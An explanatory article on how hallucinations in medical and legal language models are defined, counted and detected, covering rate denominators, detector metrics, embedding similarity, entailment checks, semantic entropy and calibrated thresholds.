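# Detecting hallucinations in specialised language models and estimating how often they occur

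## What counts as a hallucination and what a rate measures

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting which text is likely to come next, using patterns from a large body of earlier writing. A hallucination is a statement in the model's output that is false or that is not supported by the source it should be based on. Hallucinations usually read as fluently as the text around them. They matter more in a discharge letter or a court filing than in a chat about films, because they can do real damage there. People who build and buy models for such work therefore want to know how to spot hallucinations and how often they occur.

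A specialised language model is a model or product adapted to one field. Developers can adapt a general model by training it further on text from the field, which is also called fine-tuning. Or they can leave the model as it is and use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection such as treatment guidelines or past court judgments and adds the passages it finds to the prompt for the model to answer from. Some products combine both methods.

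Neither fine-tuning nor retrieval eliminates hallucinations. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports hallucination rates of 23–25% for models fine-tuned on reports of clot removal in stroke patients. One model described arteries that the report's findings never mentioned. With retrieval, the rate depends heavily on the documents used. In *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, 2% of a chatbot's answers about cancer contained a hallucination when it drew on curated cancer information, 18% when it drew on Google results, and 39% without retrieval.

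Published hallucination rates vary widely across the medical literature. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026), a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, gives a range from 1.47% to 61.6%, "depending on the task complexity and evaluation methodology". It credits the range to *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025), a review of 30 studies. The review's main text contains neither number, though it does call the evaluation frameworks "highly heterogeneous". The lower figure matches one in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). Asgari and colleagues, who work at the clinical software vendor Tortus AI, had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences from 18 versions of a note-writing system.

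Some of the spread in medical rates is real, though it doesn't show that the worst summariser is forty times as bad as the best. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* tested seven models of the 2024 generation on the same digestive cases, and the share of responses with a hallucination ranged from 21.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The cases and the method of review were the same for every model, so the gap reflects differences between the models. Rates also depend on the task. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* found hallucinations in 74.4% of 2,520 assessments of medical images, and giving the models some clinical context cut the rate from 83.5% to 67.4%.

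Newer models can have far lower measured rates. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, from October 2026, reports no hallucinations for Gemini 3.1 Pro on questions about a hip disease. But it covered only 36 responses in each language, and 0 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%.

The rest of the spread comes from differences in what reviewers count as a hallucination and what they divide by to get a rate. Readers often cannot find out which definition and denominator a study used. Khoruzhaya and colleagues reviewed 216 studies and found that 211 did not refer to any reporting standard.

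### False, unsupported and missing

The definition above joins two errors, false statements and unsupported ones, and an output can contain one without the other. MDedge, a medical news outlet, quotes Wael Salloum, a cofounder of the clinical AI firm Mendel, on summaries that gave "no known drug allergies" for patients who had allergies. If the patient's record listed the allergy, the line is both false and unsupported.

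If a patient's record contains a mistake because somebody ticked the wrong box years ago, a summary that copies it is faithful to its source but still false and dangerous. If the record doesn't mention allergies and the model writes "allergic to penicillin", the statement is unsupported even if the patient happens to be allergic. A reviewer who compares the summary with the record will catch the lucky guess but miss the copied mistake, while one who knows the patient and checks only for truth will catch only the copied mistake.

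Studies define hallucination differently. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, published in July 2026, calls medical hallucination "an umbrella term" and splits it into seven types. One type is false or outdated medical facts, and another is neglect, distortion or fabrication of the context the user provided. The list also includes unsafe recommendations and failure to follow instructions, which a narrower study would not count. *Trial Files*, on summaries of clinical trials, counts "any fabricated, incorrect, or unsupported statement". *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* separates inaccuracy from hallucination, so it might well class a misreported trial size as an inaccuracy, while *Trial Files* would count it as a hallucination. Reviewers can also disagree about what a single definition covers.

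A hallucination rate should exclude omissions, because an omission leaves no statement to check. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of discharge instructions, defines an omission as the absence of important clinical information that was in the reference text and is needed for safe care. Omissions can be more common than hallucinations. Asgari and colleagues found omissions at a rate of 3.45%, more than double the rate they found for hallucinations. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a 2026 stroke study, a single model working alone had a hallucination rate of 33.6% and an omission rate of 38.5%.

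Hallucinations and omissions also trade off, because a model that states fewer facts has fewer chances to get one wrong. *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information* tested three systems on summarising intensive-care records. GPT-4 wrote the fullest summaries and was the only one that hallucinated (four times, with minor clinical significance). A low hallucination rate reported without an omission rate may just mean that the model wrote very little.

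### Units and denominators

Different error rates can all be correct for the same text, depending on how they are calculated. Suppose a system writes two notes. The first makes two claims, one of them wrong, and the second makes eighteen claims, all correct. One claim in twenty is wrong, so the error rate across all claims is 5%. The first note has an error rate of 50% and the second 0%, so the average per note is 25%. One of the two notes contains an error, so the share of notes with an error is 50%.

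The same outputs can give different hallucination rates depending on how the rate is calculated. In *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system for a Taiwanese hospital in which nurses dictate, speech recognition software transcribes the recording, and GPT-4o arranges the transcript into a structured note. They tested it on 327 samples. When GPT-4o worked from transcripts typed by people, the mean hallucination rate within a sample was 2.35%, but 28 samples (8.56%) contained at least one hallucination.

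Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 27%, the average share of unsupported content in the notes that had any hallucination. The dictations were short (about 45 characters, words and numbers each), so a single unsupported claim makes up a large share of a note.

The choice of unit even changes which input looks better. Su and colleagues also fed GPT-4o the output of a speech recogniser that they had fine-tuned on nurses' speech. The mean rate rose slightly, to 2.51%, but the number of affected samples fell to 26 (7.95%). That is a difference of only two samples, and the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely, so neither input is clearly better. A recogniser without the extra training was clearly worse on both measures, with a mean rate of 8.98% and 20% of samples affected.

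The 2.51% in the abstract needs careful interpretation. Su and colleagues checked every note against the human transcript, so if the speech recogniser misheard a word and GPT-4o copied it faithfully, the copy counted as a hallucination. This is a reasonable way to measure the whole system, but it can overstate how often the language model itself hallucinates. The checking was done by a judge model (a language model prompted to decide whether an output is correct or supported), and this was GPT-4o, which had also written the notes. Nurses reviewed the drafts, but nobody measured how well the judge's verdicts matched theirs. The unit is also a little unclear, because Su and colleagues describe a share of claims in their methods but a share of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) under their results table.

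Where a study gives only a rate per sentence, some arithmetic shows what it could mean per document. If each sentence has a probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, then a note of *n* sentences contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Asgari and colleagues' rate of 1.47% is roughly *p* = 0.015. The formula gives 1 − 0.985²⁰, or about 26%, for a note of 20 sentences, and 78% for a document of 100 sentences. A vendor that reports a rate of 1.5% per sentence and a hospital that reports hallucinations in one note in four can therefore be describing the same finding.

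Independence is a strong assumption, however. At an error rate of 1.5% per sentence, a note of 20 sentences contains 0.3 wrong sentences on average. If errors always came in threes, because one misreading spoils a whole passage, only 10% of notes would contain any. The rate per sentence is the same whether errors are independent or clustered, so a hospital cannot tell from it which is the case.

Other studies use other denominators. *AI in conjunctivitis research* divides the number of fake or inaccurate references a model produces by the total number of references it produces. *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* reports hallucinations as a share of the model's mistakes, which doesn't show how often the model hallucinates. Two of its set-ups had shares of 37% and 38%, even though the first produced 105 hallucinations and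 the second 51, because the second made about half as many mistakes in total.

The strangest denominator for a newcomer is probably the one behind some of the most widely quoted figures. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a hallucination rate of 59% in November 2026. That does not mean that 59% of its answers are false. The figure comes from a test of factual questions in areas such as health, law and business, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as

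incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The hallucination rate in *AA-Omniscience* excludes questions that the model answers correctly. Of the remaining questions, it measures how often the model guesses wrongly instead of admitting that it does not know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed the test this way because most benchmarks reward a guess over an honest refusal.

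Converting the 59% into a share of all questions requires the model's accuracy, which is the share of all questions it answers correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 79%. If Astra's accuracy were 70%, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would have failed to answer 30% of the questions correctly. It would have given wrong answers to 59% of that 30%, or about 18% of all questions. The result would be 24% if its accuracy were 60%, and 13% if it were 78%.

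The published scores for Fable 5.2 allow a rough estimate of its hallucination rate. Its net score on the test is 67. If that is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the firm's description implies, then it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It failed to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. The most accurate model on the test therefore gives a wrong answer more than half the time when it doesn't give a right one. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates at 8%. A model can have a low rate even if it answers few questions correctly, as long as it avoids giving wrong answers to most of the others.

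Developers also publish their own "hallucination rates". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of 6.2, first listed a rate of 4.2%, then 2% within three hours. The figure for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the post showed its best estimates. On AA-Omniscience, the two models scored 51% and 92% respectively, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The newer model has the lower rate in both sources, but the rates are not otherwise comparable.

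### When a detector does the counting

Calculating any of these fractions requires knowing which statements are hallucinations. A hospital that generates tens of thousands of notes a month cannot have experts read them all twice, so it uses a detector, which is any automatic procedure that labels an output as hallucinated or not. Detectors also make mistakes. Here is an invented example with 1,000 claims, of which 50 are hallucinations.

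| | Hallucinated | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, which some papers call recall or coverage, is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of sound claims that it does not flag, 855 out of 950, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are hallucinations, 40 out of 135, or only about 30%.

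The precision is low compared with the other two figures because sound claims outnumber hallucinations by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate on sound claims produces many false alarms. If 300 of 1,000 claims were hallucinated, the same detector would flag 240 of them along with 70 sound claims, and its precision would be 77%. Precision measured on a test set with many hallucinations will therefore not apply to a product that rarely hallucinates.

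Most detectors give each output a score and flag those that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against the false positive rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound output, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

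AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged, even though a fixed threshold would then flag far fewer outputs. A high AUROC is therefore good evidence that a detector can rank suspicious outputs first for human review, but it doesn't show how many outputs are hallucinated.

Detecting hallucinations and estimating how often they occur are separate tasks. The detector in the table flags 135 of 1,000 claims, or 13.5%, when the true hallucination rate is 5%, so treating the share of flagged claims as the rate overstates it nearly threefold. A detector much worse at finding hallucinations could still flag exactly 5% of claims. If it flagged 10 of the 50 hallucinations and 40 sound claims, its total would be correct even though it missed four out of five hallucinations. An analyst who knows the sensitivity and specificity of the detector in the table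 can correct its 13.5% to 5%, but still can't tell which 95 of the 135 flags are wrong.

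## Comparing an answer with a source by semantic similarity

The simplest detectors compare an answer with a text it should agree with, and flag the answer if the two differ too much in meaning. That text may be a reference answer written by an expert, a passage found by a retrieval system or, in some theoretical work, the statements in a model's training data. The choice of text limits which errors the detector can catch, because comparing an answer with a source misses any mistake the answer copied from that source.

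Software cannot compare meanings directly, so it first converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text, built so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. The model that does this is an encoder, and it typically produces between several hundred and a few thousand numbers per text. The usual way to compare two embeddings **a** and **b** is to treat them as arrows and take the cosine of the angle between them:

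cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (‖**a**‖ × ‖**b**‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. An arrow's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose the source has the embedding (1, 2, 2) and the answer has (2, 1, 2). Their dot product is 1×2 + 2×1 + 2×2 = 8. Both vectors have length √9 = 3, so their cosine similarity is 8/(3×3), or about 0.89. The hallucination score is 1 minus this similarity, or about 0.11. A detector that flags scores above 0.5 would not flag this answer.

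Fallah, Gooran and colleagues (*SLPL SHROOM at SemEval2024 Task 06*, 2024) used this procedure with a multilingual encoder called LaBSE and a threshold of 0.5. It was one of their entries to SHROOM, a 2024 competition in hallucination detection. The organisers, Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (*SemEval-2024 Task 6*, 2024), collected 4,000 outputs from systems that translate, paraphrase or define words, and had five people label each one.

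### Matching passages and tokens

A retrieval product usually has several passages to compare with. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, embeds the whole answer *r* and each passage *d*, and keeps only the best match:

score = 1 − max over *d* of cos(*r*, *d*)

The formula takes the maximum because an answer can be sound even if only one passage supports it. But an answer that correctly combines two passages may not be very close to either. In a long answer, a single invented sentence barely changes the embedding.

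Token matching looks at smaller pieces. In BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed for evaluating translations and image captions, every token gets its own embedding, which also reflects the words around it. For a source with *n* tokens *x* and an answer with *m* tokens *y*, the scores are

P = (1/*m*) × sum over *y* of the highest cos(*x*, *y*) for any *x*

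R = (1/*n*) × sum over *x* of the highest cos(*x*, *y*) for any *y*

F = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

P is more useful than R for detecting hallucinations, because it measures how much of the answer has a counterpart in the source. Zhang and colleagues call P precision, but it is unrelated to the precision of a detector. R is closer to a measure of omissions. A correct one-line answer drawn from a ten-page guideline will have a low R, which also lowers F.

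Averaging can hide a serious error. For example, if the source is "Give aspirin 75 mg daily" and the answer is "Give aspirin 750 mg daily", four of the answer's five tokens match perfectly, counting each word or number as one token. If the best match for "750" is "75", with a cosine of, say, 0.9, then P = 4.9/5 = 0.98, so the tenfold overdose lowers the score by only 0.02.

Another option is to count the answer tokens that have no close match in the source:

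score = tokens whose best match is below γ ÷ all tokens in the answer

Sinha sets γ to 0.3 and counts only content words. This should detect an invented drug name better than a wrong dose, since "750" still has a close match and the aspirin answer scores 0.

### Support is not similarity

An entailment model is a classifier that judges whether one text supports, contradicts or leaves open another. To score an answer with one, Sinha splits it into sentences, finds the passage that best supports each sentence, and uses the worst-supported sentence:

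score = 1 − min over sentences *s* of (max over passages *d* of the probability that *d* supports *s*)

If three sentences have best probabilities of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.10, the score is one minus the lowest, or 0.90. Using the average instead of the minimum would give only 0.33, because the two good sentences would partly offset the bad one.

Cosine similarity cannot show which of two sentences supports the other, because it is the same in both directions. "The patient takes warfarin and metoprolol" supports "The patient takes warfarin", but the second sentence does not support the first. Two very similar sentences can also contradict each other, and a sentence can support another with which it shares few words. In an example from Mickus and colleagues, "my tie is the color of the sky" supports "my tie is blue".

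The two approaches can be compared on the same data from SHROOM. Arzt, Azarbeik and colleagues (2024), in *TU Wien at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, matched each word to the most similar word in the other text and averaged the similarity scores, once using word embeddings and once counting the letter changes needed to turn one word into the other. They also fine-tuned a detector that Vectara had trained on entailment data. Iordanidou, Maslaris and Arampatzis (2024), in *DUTh at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, computed the similarity of sentence embeddings and used a group of trained classifiers to determine which scores were too low. The table gives the share of outputs that each method labelled correctly on two tracks, one where entrants did not know which model wrote the output and one where they did.

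| Method | Model unknown | Model known |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "not a hallucination" | 0.593 | 0.633 |
| Word embeddings (Arzt and colleagues) | 0.643 | 0.685 |
| LaBSE cosine, threshold 0.5 (Fallah and colleagues) | 0.658 | 0.706 |
| Letter changes (Arzt and colleagues) | 0.663 | 0.711 |
| Organisers' baseline, a small judge model | 0.697 | 0.745 |
| Sentence embeddings with classifiers (Iordanidou and colleagues) | 0.744 | 0.755 |
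| Entailment model (Fallah and colleagues) | 0.780 | 0.777 |
| Fine-tuned Vectara detector (Arzt and colleagues) | 0.809 | 0.806 |
| Best entry on each track | 0.847 | 0.813 |

The plain cosine method beat constant guessing by about seven percentage points. Counting letter changes, which doesn't represent meaning, did just as well. This comparison puts LaBSE at a slight disadvantage, because Arzt and colleagues tuned their threshold on labelled data and Fallah and colleagues did not. LaBSE reached 0.737 and 0.744 with the classifiers used by Iordanidou and colleagues. They cleaned up the text first, which may account for some of the gain, but the decision rule seems to matter about as much as the encoder.

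Entailment did clearly better than similarity, partly because the organisers had asked their annotators whether the reference supported everything in the output, which is what an entailment model checks. According to Mickus and colleagues, the annotators split three to two on about 30% of the items, which also limited how high any system could score. The best system from Arzt and colleagues was right on 95% of the items where all five annotators agreed, and on 81% overall.

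### Setting the threshold

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, read the code of nine tools that compare texts by cosine similarity and found thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95. One component of LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building retrieval systems, accepts an answer as correct if its cosine similarity with the reference is at least 0.8. The toy answer above, at 0.89, would pass that check but fail one with a threshold of 0.95.

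With labelled outputs, a developer can try many thresholds and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy. Arzt and colleagues chose thresholds of 0.35 for letter changes and 0.3 for word embeddings this way. But accuracy is a poor target when hallucinations are rare. If 2% of outputs are hallucinated, a detector that never flags anything is 98% accurate.

A hospital that is mainly worried about missing hallucinations can set a target sensitivity instead. It collects known hallucinations, scores them, and picks the highest threshold that still flags, say, 95% of them. If the collection is small, sensitivity on new hallucinations could easily be lower.

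Conformal calibration adds a guarantee to this. The known hallucinations form the calibration set, and the developer chooses an acceptable miss rate α, such as 5%. The steps are:

1. Score all *n* hallucinations in the calibration set and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. Compute (*n* + 1) × α and round down to a whole number *k*.
3. Use the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold, and flag any new output that scores at least that much.

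With 99 known hallucinations and α = 5%, *k* is 5. If the fifth-lowest score is 0.10, the detector flags every answer that scores 0.10 or higher, including the toy answer at 0.11. Sinha's version rounds *k* up, which can push the miss rate slightly above α. With fewer than 19 known hallucinations, *k* is 0, and the detector can guarantee a 95% catch rate only by flagging everything.

If the scores are exchangeable, a new hallucination is guaranteed at least a 95% chance of scoring at or above the threshold. Exchangeability means that the new hallucination is like one more draw from the same pool, so every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and only the lowest five places are below the threshold.

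The guarantee applies to the average over all hallucinations, so a detector could catch every invented drug, miss most wrong doses and still meet its target if wrong doses were rare. It also does not cover false alarms.

Exchangeability is the weak point in practice, because a new model, hospital or type of document can change the scores. Sinha calibrated one combined score, the average of the passage, token and entailment scores above, to the same 95% target on two datasets. The threshold was 0.474 for the dataset whose hallucinations were answers swapped in from other questions, and 0.060 for the dataset whose hallucinations were written by ChatGPT. Hallucinations in the second dataset scored 0.33 on average, so the first threshold would probably have missed most of them, while the second was so low that it flagged every sound answer too. Calibrating on artificial errors is therefore unreliable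 for a product whose real errors are subtler.

### Doses, negations and parties

Specialised documents are often long, and the errors that matter in them can be a single word. A simplified encoder shows why that is a problem. Suppose it represents a text by averaging one arrow per word, all of equal length, and the arrows for different words are at right angles. If two texts of *n* different words are identical except for one word, their cosine is

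1 − 1/*n*

With one word changed, the similarity is still 0.95 for a 20-word sentence and 0.995 for a 200-word passage, even if the new word is unrelated to the original. Real encoders account for context, so their figures differ, but longer text still dilutes the change. Splitting the text into sentences helps but loses some context. For example, "It was stopped in March" is hard to check without knowing which drug "it" refers to.

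Encoders can score a contradiction as more similar to the original sentence than a harmless rewording. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence saying that funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gives 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose encoders fail a similar test.

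Frias convincingly attributes this to word overlap. Reversing an instruction usually changes only a word or two, while paraphrasing it replaces most of them. In his test sentences, reversals shared about 72% of their combined vocabulary with the original, and faithful paraphrases only 6%. Two otherwise matching instructions about patients with chest tightness, one saying "Withhold the study drug" and the other "Administer the study drug", had a cosine similarity of 0.96. When he compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the two best encoders separated them fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90. Some embeddings therefore contain the relevant information, but a single cosine threshold uses it poorly. His test sets had only ten pairs per category.

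Swapping the parties in a contract can be even harder to spot. "The tenant owes the landlord £5,000" and "The landlord owes the tenant £5,000" contain the same words, so Arzt and colleagues' word-matching method gives them the maximum similarity of 1. Encoders that use context can detect the difference, but *Sentence Smith* (2025) found that they still make mistakes with swapped roles, and more often with negation.

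Semantic similarity also handles numbers poorly. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" raised a sentence's BERTScore by 0.28%. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 encoders on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, here 20% and 5%. On average, the correct answer was closer to the question just 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This test is harder than noticing that a dose has changed, because the encoder has to represent which number satisfies the condition, but the result still suggests that embeddings capture quantities badly.

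An encoder trained on the field may well help with vocabulary, because general encoders often split an unfamiliar drug name into common fragments, and two different drugs can share fragments. But Deng and colleagues found little benefit for numbers. On whole numbers, the two finance encoders they tested scored 53.4% and 51.7%, while the best general encoder scored 53.7%.

BERTScore has an optional correction for rare terms, which weights each token by

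−log(share of reference sentences that contain it)

A drug name found in one of 1,000 sentences then counts about ten times as much as a word found in half of them. A wrong drug name therefore lowers the similarity score more, provided that its best match in the source is poor.

### Distances between distributions

Two methods from 2025 compare whole collections of embeddings rather than single pairs. In *Hallucination Detection*, Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro (2025) put 64 questions about events between September 2022 and September 2023 to Llama 2 and Llama 3. They counted all of Llama 2's answers as hallucinated because its training data ended in September 2022, and all of Llama 3's answers as sound because its data ran up to December 2023.

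They extracted keywords from each answer, embedded them and measured the distances between answers with the Minkowski formula:

distance = (sum of |*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

The toy vectors (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2) differ by 1, 1 and 0 in their three components. The distance between them is 1.41 for *p* = 2 (ordinary straight-line distance), 2 for *p* = 1, and 4 for *p* = 0.5.

Ricco and colleagues then fitted one smooth curve to the distances among hallucinated answers and another to the distances among sound ones. For a new answer, they measured its distances to the answers in each group, calculated how likely each set of distances was under that group's curve, and assigned the answer to the group with the higher total log-likelihood.

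The best version was right 66% of the time and the worst reported version 47%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best settings were chosen using the test answers themselves, so 66% is probably an overestimate. A more basic problem is that every hallucinated answer came from Llama 2 and every sound one from Llama 3, so a detector could do well just by telling the two models' writing apart.

Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG*, compare the prompt, including any retrieved passages, with the answer. Instead of using a separate encoder, they take the hidden states, the numbers that the language model itself computes for each token. Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, is in its squared form

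average similarity within the prompt + average similarity within the answer − 2 × average similarity between the two

If the averages are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, the result is 0.3. If the similarity between prompt and answer rises to 0.65, the result drops to 0. Raw values are hard to compare between texts of different lengths, so Oblovatny and colleagues check each value against 2,048 randomised versions and use one minus the resulting p-value as the hallucination score.

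With Mistral-7B, the method had an AUROC of 0.93 on short reading-comprehension questions. On longer texts, which are closer to what a retrieval product handles, the AUROC fell to 0.69 for question answering and 0.60 for news summaries. The method also needs labelled examples to choose which parts of the model to read hidden states from. Entailment data can replace labelled hallucinations, but the results depend on the dataset. On the reading-comprehension questions, one entailment dataset gave an AUROC of 0.86 and another gave 0.41, which is worse than chance. A hospital that uses a closed model over the internet cannot apply the method because it has no access to the hidden states.

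## Comparing repeated answers with one another

Often there is no trusted text to check an answer against. A detector can instead ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree. A language model normally chooses each token partly at random, according to probabilities it has computed, so its answers will vary unless those probabilities strongly favour one answer, in which case it will give that answer nearly every time.

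*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. The cancer drug sotorasib targets a mutation called KRAS G12C. When a model was repeatedly asked the same question about the drug's target, it sometimes answered KRAS G12C and sometimes KRAS G12D, a different mutation. The paper calls such errors confabulations, meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them.

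### Semantic entropy

Counting different wordings would overstate the disagreement, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to deal with this. It measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings, in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, typically ten, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
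2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups.

Requiring entailment in both directions keeps a specific answer such as "Aspirin, 75 mg daily" apart from a vague one such as "aspirin".

The entropy is

SE = −sum over groups *c* of *p*(*c*) × ln *p*(*c*)

where *p*(*c*) is the total probability of the answers in group *c*. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Merging the first two gives 0.33, which better reflects how little the model's answers really differ.

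Many commercial models don't reveal their probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also tested a discrete version, in which *p*(*c*) is simply the share of answers in the group. If ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the score is

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.90

The score is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings score 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. Ten identical answers score 0, whether correct or wrong.

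On trivia questions, Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 3.89 distinct meanings among ten answers when the model got the question wrong, and 1.89 when it got it right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83, and counting the distinct meanings did almost as well, at 0.79. Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. They withheld the source passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few errors with them. The 0.790 therefore applies to models answering from memory, whereas a retrieval product gives the model source passages to use.

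The grouping step can go wrong too. Farquhar and colleagues asked when a television service was launched, and some answers gave the full date while others gave only the year. The method put these in different groups and therefore flagged a correct answer as a likely hallucination.

### Scoring a single answer

Semantic entropy is a score for the question, so every answer to it gets the same score. If nine of ten answers are right and one is wrong, the entropy is only 0.33, so a user who receives the wrong answer gets no warning.

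SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) scores the text that the user receives. It samples further answers to the same prompt and compares each sentence of the original answer with all of them. In one version, an entailment model estimates the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence, and the sentence's score is the average. If seven of ten samples clearly contradict a sentence and the other three clearly don't, the sentence scores about 0.7. In the example above, the odd answer would score about 0.9. Because the method scores each sentence separately, it also suits long answers, which rarely have exactly the same meaning as one another.

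*SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) compares SelfCheckGPT with semantic entropy on several sets of questions. With Llama-2-7b, SelfCheckGPT had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy on trivia (0.81 against 0.76) but a lower one on the biomedical questions of BioASQ (0.71 against 0.87).

SINdex, the paper's own method, did best on both, with 0.82 and 0.94. It groups answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings instead of by entailment, and multiplies each group's share by the average similarity within the group. One reason for the change is that two-way entailment can separate answers that agree. For example, "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" entails "The answer is Saturn", but the reverse doesn't hold.

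The 0.94 probably overstates SINdex's performance. Abdaljalil and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the reference answer's, so similar measurements determined both how answers were grouped and which counted as correct. Cosine similarity is also a risky way to group medical answers, because a sentence and its negation can have a similarity of 0.98. Finally, the adjustment for loose groups can give a less consistent set of answers a lower inconsistency score. Five groups of two answers score 1.61 if the answers within each group are identical, but 1.58 if their similarity is 0.96.

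### Keeping similarity continuous

Grouping forces a yes-or-no decision on every pair of answers. Graph methods avoid this by treating each answer as a point and linking every pair with a weight equal to their similarity. One such score, from Lin, Trivedi and Sun in 2023, uses the eigenvalues λ of a matrix called the normalised graph Laplacian, which summarises how well connected the points are:

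score = sum over all eigenvalues of max(0, 1 − λ)

The score works like a count of groups that can take fractional values. Take two answers with similarity *w*, each with a similarity of 1 to itself. The eigenvalues are 0 and 2*w*/(1 + *w*), and the score comes to

1 + (1 − *w*) ÷ (1 + *w*)

Two identical answers score 1, two unrelated answers score 2, and two answers with a similarity of 0.5 score 1.33. If one answer gives a full date and the other only the year, the difference would add a little to the score instead of counting as a full disagreement. The score still depends on the similarity measure, which may rate two answers as nearly identical when they differ only in the dose.

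### Combining several scores

No single score is best for every model and dataset. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, combined four: semantic entropy, a variant of it with a different grouping algorithm, the graph score above, and the overlap in wording between answers. The scores have different scales, so the method first converts each one to a p-value using a calibration set of prompts that the model answers correctly:

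p = (1 + number of calibration prompts that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + size of the calibration set)

A small p-value means that few correctly answered prompts produce so much disagreement. The method then sorts the *K* p-values from smallest to largest and flags the prompt if, for any *j*, the *j*-th one is no larger than

α × *j* ÷ (*K* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*))

where α is the acceptable false alarm rate. The full version makes these limits slightly stricter, to allow for the finite size of the calibration set.

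With four scores and α = 10%, the limits are 1.2%, 2.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. Suppose a prompt has p-values of 2%, 3%, 3% and 20%. The smallest exceeds 1.2% and the second exceeds 2.4%, but the third is below 3.6%, so the method flags the prompt. It does so because three scores are fairly unusual, even though none is extreme enough on its own.

This controls the false alarm rate. If the calibration set is large enough and new prompts resemble the calibration prompts, the method will very probably flag at most a share α of the prompts that the model answers correctly. Sinha's calibration on known hallucinations limited misses but not false alarms. Li and colleagues offer no guarantee about misses, because nobody knows in advance what scores hallucinations will get.

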